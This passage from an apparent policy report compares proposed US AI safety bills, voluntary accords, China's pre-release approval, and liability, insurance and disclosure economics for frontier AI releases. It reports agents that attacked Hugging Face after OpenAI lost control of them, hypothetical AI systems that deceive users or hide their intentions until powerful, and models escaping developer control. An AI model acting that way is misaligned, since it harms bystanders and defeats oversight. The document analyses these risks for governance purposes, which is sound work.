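| SAFE AI Act draft | Planned internal use or release | Binding government standards | Government staff inside the company | Commerce secretary can block release |

The July text of the FRONTIER Act covered companies based on their computing power, revenue and spending, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill. Its definition of catastrophic risk, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), used the same casualty and damage thresholds as SB 53, so it left out harms like Grok's images.

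The SAFE AI Act draft has the strictest rules on internal use. If it had been in force in February, an independent reviewer would have examined GPT-5.3-Codex before OpenAI's own staff used it widely, and the dispute over an ambiguous clause might never have arisen. The draft would also let the regulator limit how fast a developer's models improve and require human oversight of AI research. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. That rule seems to fit the attack on Hugging Face well, because Hugging Face was a bystander and nobody had asked the agents to attack it.

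Hashim and colleagues consider the draft the strongest of the three but object to its timetable. The commerce secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. By comparison, OpenAI took seven months to go from GPT-5.3-Codex to a model it rated Critical.

The sponsors say the emergency power is narrow. Jacobs described it as a way to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The power's scope depends a great deal on what "immediate" means.

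A draft bill from Anthropic would let the government block a model only if there were a foreseeable and imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A newly released model may be extremely dangerous even if no attack is imminent because no attacker has started yet. By the time officials could prove that an attack was imminent, it might be too late to withhold the model.

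Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the company's draft bill could make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. Anthropic calls its proposals sensible policies that Congress should act on. They would require independent evaluators to report an imminent danger to the government within 72 hours. This is more than federal law requires today, but the bill's high bar for blocking a model would undercut the reporting requirement.

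Even so, the politics have moved quickly. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were still working in September on a draft that would have combined a duty of care and a power to block models with an override of state AI laws. Congress may still return to that compromise.

### The White House Accord

The Trump administration has relied on voluntary arrangements. ArcaMax reported in June that the president had signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. On 29 September, he and developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI.

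Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed under the accord to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies may hire auditors before it is settled what they should check.

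No statute penalises a company that misses these dates. Two weeks before the signing, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations complained to Senate leaders that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" (ARI, 2026). That is legally right, but in practice a developer has reasons not to annoy a government that buys its products and controls exports of the chips it needs. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act as a formal version of the administration's current approach. A formal version would be fairer, because a company could see the standard it had to meet and challenge a refusal in court.

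### Prior approval in China

China has required prior approval since August 2023. Its interim measures on generative AI require a company to complete a security assessment and a filing before it offers the mainland public a service that could influence public opinion, which in practice means nearly any chatbot. The company sends its documents and test results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials there may test the service before the national office makes the final decision. Although the government calls this process a filing, a company that launches without completing it risks an order to shut down.

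A technical standard from February 2024 sets out the tests. A company prepares at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of them. The company also prepares at least 500 harmless questions, and the model may refuse no more than 5 per cent of those. The first requirement is almost the same as xAI's 1-in-20 rule and has the same weakness. American frameworks could usefully copy the limit on refusing harmless questions, because it stops a developer from passing by making its model refuse everything.

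China's approval system has delayed some products, but a large industry has still developed. Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 and couldn't open it to everyone until 31 August. By the end of March 2025, the authorities had cleared 346 services. They publish approvals but not refusals, so outsiders can't tell how many unsafe products they have stopped.

Approval has also done little to make the underlying models hard to misuse. The standard lists 31 risks, including discrimination and privacy violations, but political content comes first, and none of the tests resembles OpenAI's search for attacks on a browser. R1-0528, which did badly in the American jailbreak tests, came from DeepSeek, a company with an approved chatbot. The testers ran a downloaded copy without the filters on DeepSeek's website, so the results don't show that the approved service was equally weak. The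 Chinese rules apply to public services and apparently let a developer publish weights that behave very differently when someone else runs them.

### The case for approval

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) explains that the threat of a lawsuit can fail to make companies careful because a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a release has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the expected loss to a developer worth $500 billion is only $500 million. The developer has no financial reason to spend $2 billion on removing the danger, even though doing so would prevent $10 billion in expected harm. A rule that applies before release doesn't depend on what the company could pay afterwards.

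The argument is stronger because payments can't bring back the victims of a pandemic and an order can't retrieve a published model. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) compares AI with nuclear materials and dangerous pathogens, for which the government defines levels of hazard and the safeguards each level requires. It proposes the same for AI, with independent examiners working inside companies. The comparison helps show who should set the standard, but it exaggerates how well anyone can measure the hazard of AI. Physicists can calculate how much plutonium is dangerous, whereas OpenAI couldn't reliably test whether GPT-5.3-Codex could act alone.

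Maloy argues more modestly that developers should show they have "done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. This is hard to dispute, and several systems released before their safety reports would have failed that requirement.

### The case against

Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI, thinks that trying to write perfect rules and freeze them "won't work" because the technology moves too fast. In a statement on Capitol Releases, he says he prefers competing private verifiers who are accountable for real-world results. Competition could make verifiers quicker and more expert than officials, but it could also reward the most lenient ones, as it did among the agencies that rated mortgage securities before 2008. The government could prevent this by assigning the verifiers or punishing those that miss a danger.

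Business groups object to outside checks of either kind. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, which represents technology companies, said that the audits in the FRONTIER Act's predecessor could endanger trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Bank examiners and drug regulators routinely handle valuable secrets, so that risk is a better argument for strict confidentiality rules than for having no audits.

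Delay is a bigger drawback. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and its successor in mid-November, so a 90-day review starting on the first model's launch day would have ended after the second was released. Defenders would also have had to wait for a tool that finds security holes. A short statutory deadline would limit the delay, but only if the agency could finish in time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a review before release is only as strong as the staff and tools of the US government's testing centre. It adds that with roughly five frontier labs to cover, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new private testing industry.

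Critics of licensing also worry about capture, where the companies an agency regulates come to control it. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain, argued in 2023 that large companies were promoting fear of AI because they did not want to compete with open-source developers. An expensive approval process would favor companies that can afford lawyers. Applying it only to the few most capable models would reduce that problem, since training such a model already requires a large budget.

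CSIS recalls that OpenAI once openly advocated licensing powerful models, and Sam Altman proposed a licensing agency to senators in May 2023. Two years later, he told another Senate committee that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI. He may sincerely have changed his mind about the competition with China, but China already required approval for public chatbots by then, and its developers kept releasing strong models.

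The Chinese example suggests that requiring approval needn't destroy an industry. It doesn't settle the worry about rivals, because a serious test for cyberattacks or biological weapons would take longer than a test on forbidden topics. The case for requiring approval is strongest for powerful open-weight models, because they can't be recalled after release. If a model stays on the developer's computers, a well-staffed regulator with the power to suspend it could correct many mistakes after launch, though it couldn't reverse an attack that had already happened.

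## What a bad release costs a developer

A developer that expects to pay heavily for a careless release has a financial reason to wait until its safeguards work, but the revenue from a new model is a financial reason to launch. Courts and regulators have rarely made AI developers pay for missing safeguards, so the most useful figures come from recent cases against social media companies.

### The deterrence formula

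The standard economic model of deterrence multiplies three numbers:

expected cost = chance of harm × chance of being held liable for it × amount the company pays

The amount can't exceed what the company is able to pay.

Suppose a release has a 10 per cent chance of causing $1 billion in harm, and the victims would win in court half the time. The expected harm is $100 million, but the developer's expected cost is only $50 million. If a safeguard that removes the danger costs $70 million, a company that cares only about money will leave it out, even though it costs less than the harm it would prevent. Courts could correct this by doubling the damages whenever the victims win, which is the usual economic argument for punitive damages.

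The formula leaves out legal fees and damage to the company's reputation, which make a bad release more expensive. It also treats a company as a single decision-maker. An executive who gets the credit for a launch may have left by the time a lawsuit over it ends.

### A hypothetical early launch

A developer could realistically have annual revenue of $60 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year at that rate.

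The other assumptions are invented. The developer can launch a model now without an important safeguard, or wait a month and include it. Launching now brings in an extra $500 million in revenue, of which $200 million is profit, but has a 20 per cent chance of causing serious harm. If it does, the developer has a 25 per cent chance of having to pay each of the penalties below, so the overall chance is 5 per cent for each.

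| Consequence | Amount | Expected cost | Chance of paying that would cancel the profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One maximum penalty under SB 53 | $1 million | $50,000 | None is high enough |
| EU AI Act fine of 3% of turnover | $1.8 billion | $90 million | 11% |
| UCL penalty of $2,500 for each of 1 million users | $2.5 billion | $125 million | 8% |
| Large jury award | $300 million | $15 million | 67% |

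None of these would deter the launch alone, but together they have an expected cost of about $230 million, so the company should wait. This result is sensitive to the chance of having to pay after harm. If that chance fell from 25 to 20 per cent, the total would drop to $184 million and launching early would be more profitable than waiting.

SB 53 and the AI Act also allow fines when nobody has been hurt, so the chance of paying one could be well above 5 per cent. That higher chance makes the European fine a more serious threat but hardly matters for the Californian one, because even if a $1 million penalty were certain, it would equal less than an hour and a half of the extra revenue.

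The UCL penalty is the hardest to predict because it depends on how a judge counts violations. This uncertainty gives cautious companies a reason to settle, but it also lets optimistic ones assume the penalty will be tiny.

### What Meta has paid

In March 2026, a California jury held Meta and YouTube liable for a young woman's addiction to social media. Days earlier, a New Mexico jury had found that Meta failed to protect children from online predators (Brown, 2026, *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm*). The California jury awarded $6 million, including punitive damages, while the New Mexico case led to $375 million in civil penalties because the state could seek a penalty for each violation.

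Meta takes in $6 million about every 16 minutes, so the California verdict mattered more as a signal of what thousands of similar claims might be worth.

The states then obtained far more when Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 of them that it had designed its platforms to addict children and hidden the dangers (Ortutay, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, August 2026). This is about 8.5 per cent of Meta's 2025 revenue, or roughly a month's worth, and nearly three times the share of turnover that the EU could take under the AI Act.

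Meta told the court that penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, which legal experts considered unlikely or impossible. It settled for $17.1 billion, just over 1 per cent of that. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, called the deal a "weak payoff attempt" (Eastman, 2026, *Meta Agrees to $17.1 Billion Multistate Settlement*).

His criticism is partly fair, since the payment covers years of conduct by a very profitable company. But Meta also agreed to cap children's daily use, stop push notifications during school hours, and strengthen age checks. Those changes could cost it more over time than they appear to, because it makes money from the hours people spend on its apps. For a chatbot developer with a similar business, an order to change the product might be a better deterrent than a fine.

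The settlement shows that state consumer protection suits, like those nine states have now brought against OpenAI, can cost a technology company a substantial sum. But it came three years after the first state sued. AI developers replace their models every few months, so an executive deciding on a launch may give little weight to a payment that far away.

The published amounts for AI companies are less informative. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors is the largest, but it concerned pirated books. In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, which makes the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million, partly because the app had no effective age check. That fine is much closer to a penalty for a missing safeguard, but Luka is a small company. Character Technologies and Google kept the terms of their settlements with families private, so other developers can't use them to estimate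 the cost of a similar mistake.

### Harm too large to pay for

Shavell's point that a company can't lose more than it owns applies even to the richest developers. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's funds at $131 billion, enough to pay Meta's settlement more than seven times over. But the company has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, so after a disaster its suppliers would compete with the victims for whatever was left.

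In 2020, the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated that covid-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion. If a model helped someone cause a pandemic on that scale, $131 billion would cover less than 1 per cent of the damage.

### Harm too widely spread to prove

Lawsuits for damages can also fail when the harm is small for each person or has many causes. Suppose 1,000 people in a city fall for online scams each year, and a new model that writes convincing messages raises the number to 1,300. The model caused 300 of the losses, but any one victim can show only a 23 per cent chance that it caused theirs, and civil courts generally require more than 50 per cent. All 1,300 could lose their cases, and the developer would pay nothing for the 300 losses.

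Better records would help, because a developer's logs might show which messages its model wrote, but there are no such logs for open-weight models. Courts have sometimes relaxed the rules on proof. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court let women injured by a drug recover from manufacturers in proportion to each company's market share. That worked because the companies had all sold essentially the same drug. AI models have different safeguards, so dividing liability by market share would make a careful developer pay for harm caused by its competitors' carelessness.

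Class actions can make small losses worth suing over, but plaintiffs still have to prove that the release caused those losses. A state suing for deception doesn't have to prove this, but its suit works only if the developer said something misleading.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a professor at Touro Law, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from advanced AI lies in disasters too large for anyone to compensate. He wants courts to award punitive damages for smaller accidents that reveal the same danger, so that developers pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe, while there is still a company to sue.

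In Noema, he calls such an accident a "near miss" or "warning shot". In his example, a drug company's AI system uses deception to recruit people for a risky clinical trial. Some of them are harmed, and the developer discovers that the system doesn't share its users' goals. Ordinary damages would compensate those patients but wouldn't account for the chance that a more cunning system would have hidden its intentions until it could do far worse.

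For example, the release with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in damage has an expected harm of $10 billion. The same flaw might also have a 1-in-4 chance of causing a smaller accident that ends in a successful lawsuit. If the court added $40 billion to the damages for that accident, the developer's expected payment would rise by $10 billion, which matches the risk it imposed on everyone else.

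Weil's approach could plausibly apply to the attack on Hugging Face. The known damage was limited, but the incident showed that OpenAI could lose control of agents with serious hacking skills. A court applying the approach would ask how much worse such a failure could have been and how likely OpenAI should have considered that outcome.

*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary for a general audience, identifies two obstacles in current law. Claimants often have to prove negligence, and the law tightly limits punitive damages. Weil would apply strict liability and loosen those limits. The second change would have to be drastic, because the US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensatory damages. A near miss that caused $1 million in harm would normally support an award in the millions,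 far less than $40 billion.

The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* describes Weil's proposal to also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for models with more dangerous capabilities. Insurance would let a small company pay a large award, and it would give insurers a reason to inspect the safeguards before agreeing to cover a release. But California doesn't allow insurers to pay punitive damages, so the state would have to change that rule for the insurance requirement to work alongside the punitive damages in Weil's plan.

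### Objections to Weil's plan

A court would have to estimate the probability of a disaster, and experts' estimates differ by several orders of magnitude. In the example above, changing the chance of disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 cuts the award from $40 billion to $400 million. Each side could find respectable witnesses to support its preferred figure. This seems the most serious practical problem, though regulators who set safety requirements have to make similar judgements, usually without stating a number.

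Developers might also learn to prevent embarrassing accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil accepts this objection in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* and proposes basing the award largely on how closely the smaller harm tracks the catastrophic risk. For example, a chatbot's false medical advice might justify a small addition, and an agent's escape from a test a huge one. This is sensible, but it gives the court another difficult quantity to estimate.

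Some dangers may produce no near misses. A deceptive system could behave well until it was powerful enough to do great damage, and until then there would be nothing to punish under Weil's approach. He concedes in a post for LawAI, a legal research organisation, that liability handles such risks badly. He also accepts that liability can't easily deal with races between labs. If one company's impressive release pushes its competitors to take more risks, it would be neither fair nor feasible to make the first company pay for what the others do.

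Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argue that lawsuits should mainly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability directly addresses the central problem, that developers impose risks on other people without paying for them. He is right that a company facing the full cost would look for precautions that no regulator had thought of. His critics have the better case on dangers that give no warning, since only a rule that applies beforehand can help with those.

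### Insurers are cautious too

Private insurers aren't ready for a large insurance requirement. *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* quotes Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who said the industry doesn't "yet have enough capacity" for companies that provide models. Insurers can absorb one large loss, but a flaw in a widely used model could cause thousands of claims at once. People familiar with one AI company's policy disagreed about how much it covered, but agreed it fell far short of the potential claims.

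Insurers have also begun to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported in September that most insurers' policies still didn't mention AI, which leaves customers unsure whether they have cover. By November, exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* (Law360) explains that some British insurers have started to include AI explicitly, while American ones concentrate on excluding it.

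A broad exclusion could apply even where AI played only a small part. If an engineer used a chatbot for one calculation in a bridge design, the insurer might argue that a later collapse arose out of AI. In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) expects disputes over the new wording. Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, reported a warning from John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, that a general exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty". Brokers have an interest in selling cover, but the bridge example suggests that his concern is reasonable.

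These exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI, and affect developers indirectly. A hospital that can't insure against a chatbot's mistakes may ask the developer to promise to cover its losses, or may choose a safer product. Anthropic has already given some customers unlimited promises of this kind, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026).

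A lack of insurance strengthens deterrence, because the developer pays for its mistakes with its own money. But it also leaves injured people with less to collect if the developer fails, and it means no insurer checks the developer's safety practices.

### What Anthropic tells investors

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic made public its plan to sell shares on the stock market. The required filing, called an S-1, must describe the main risks to investors. Anthropic's risk section is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 for Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

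In its S-1 filing, Anthropic warns that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes its admission that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, may be able to cover a catastrophic incident. Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, reports that the company also tells investors its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage". Sellers notes that insurance has already failed to cover the full cost of the copyright settlement.

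Companies have a legal reason to write alarming lists like this. Investors who buy shares in a public offering can sue over an important falsehood or omission in the filing, generally without proving that the company intended to mislead them. A long list of warnings is a good defence against such lawsuits, so it is weak evidence of how likely the company thinks each danger is.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down the danger and its willingness to pay for safety in the filing, in order to look like a normal company. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing covers little of the risk to people other than investors, and proposes a second prospectus for the public. That is a fair criticism of securities law as well as of Anthropic, because the law protects people who buy shares. If Anthropic misdescribed its safeguards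 and a bad release sank the share price, its investors might recover their losses, while people the model harmed would need a separate lawsuit.

Anthropic also warns that delaying, restricting or cancelling a release for safety reasons could hurt its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Once a company answers to shareholders, they can see the financial cost of a cautious decision in the next quarter's results, but the accounts don't show the benefit, which is usually that a disaster didn't happen.

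### Investors and customers

Investors have punished some bad releases. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day in February 2023, after an advertisement showed its Bard chatbot giving a wrong answer. A year later, it lost about $90 billion in a day after its Gemini image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures of people. These are paper losses, and share prices move for many reasons. Investors seemed mainly worried that Google was falling behind OpenAI, and that worry can push a company to release sooner.

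Grok's image scandal had no such visible effect. SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, raised $75 billion from investors in June 2026 (Newcomer and Dotan, 2026). This is weak evidence about Grok, because investors were also buying into a rocket and satellite business, but the scandal didn't prevent one of the largest share sales in history. Legal costs might still change investors' minds. In November, Silverman (2026) reported that Oregon and Virginia had sued SpaceX over allegations that Grok made child sex abuse images. The company blames users who deliberately bypassed its safeguards.

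Customers don't seem to have punished OpenAI for the Hugging Face attack either. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic struggled compared with OpenAI in the third quarter, when the attack happened. He attributes this to the quality of the two companies' models and to Anthropic's policy on retaining customers' data. OpenAI might have grown faster without the attack, but any loss was too small to stand out. No one has published evidence that the criticism of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 for missing safety reports measurably affected sales.

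Buyers may become more careful as they give agents access to their systems. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* treats misbehaving models as an investment risk that could take the form of legal liability and tighter regulation. If that is right, investors will care about safety mostly to the extent that courts and governments make unsafe releases expensive.

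### Whether liability would block useful releases

Large penalties could also discourage releases that would do more good than harm. A developer pays for the damage its model causes but receives only part of the benefit, especially when people use the model for free. A hospital that uses a model to fix a security hole protects thousands of patients who pay the developer nothing. If the developer is liable for every misuse of the same skill, it might sensibly withhold the model even though the public would be better off with it.

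Lawsuits over a whooping cough vaccine drove several American manufacturers out of the market in the 1980s, until Congress created a fund in 1986 that compensated injured families and limited suits against the companies. David Linthicum, a technology analyst, told Fortune (2026) that sudden government action against AI models has a "chilling effect" on research. Unpredictable damages could have the same effect.

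The vaccine example supports clear limits on liability when a product is valuable and its maker has been careful, but it is a weak defence of a launch that skipped a cheap safeguard. xAI could have offered image editing without letting people undress strangers in photos, and making it pay for that harm wouldn't have deprived anyone of a useful product.

Heavy liability, like licensing, could also favour the largest companies. Anthropic can absorb a billion-dollar settlement, while a start-up might fail because it couldn't buy insurance. Yet if insurance isn't required, the start-up has less to lose than Anthropic and so less reason to be careful. Weil's proposal to link the required cover to a model's dangerous capabilities is a reasonable answer, because most small developers would need little or none. A small company with an extremely dangerous model would face a large insurance bill, but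 it would also be the least able to compensate anyone if the release went wrong.
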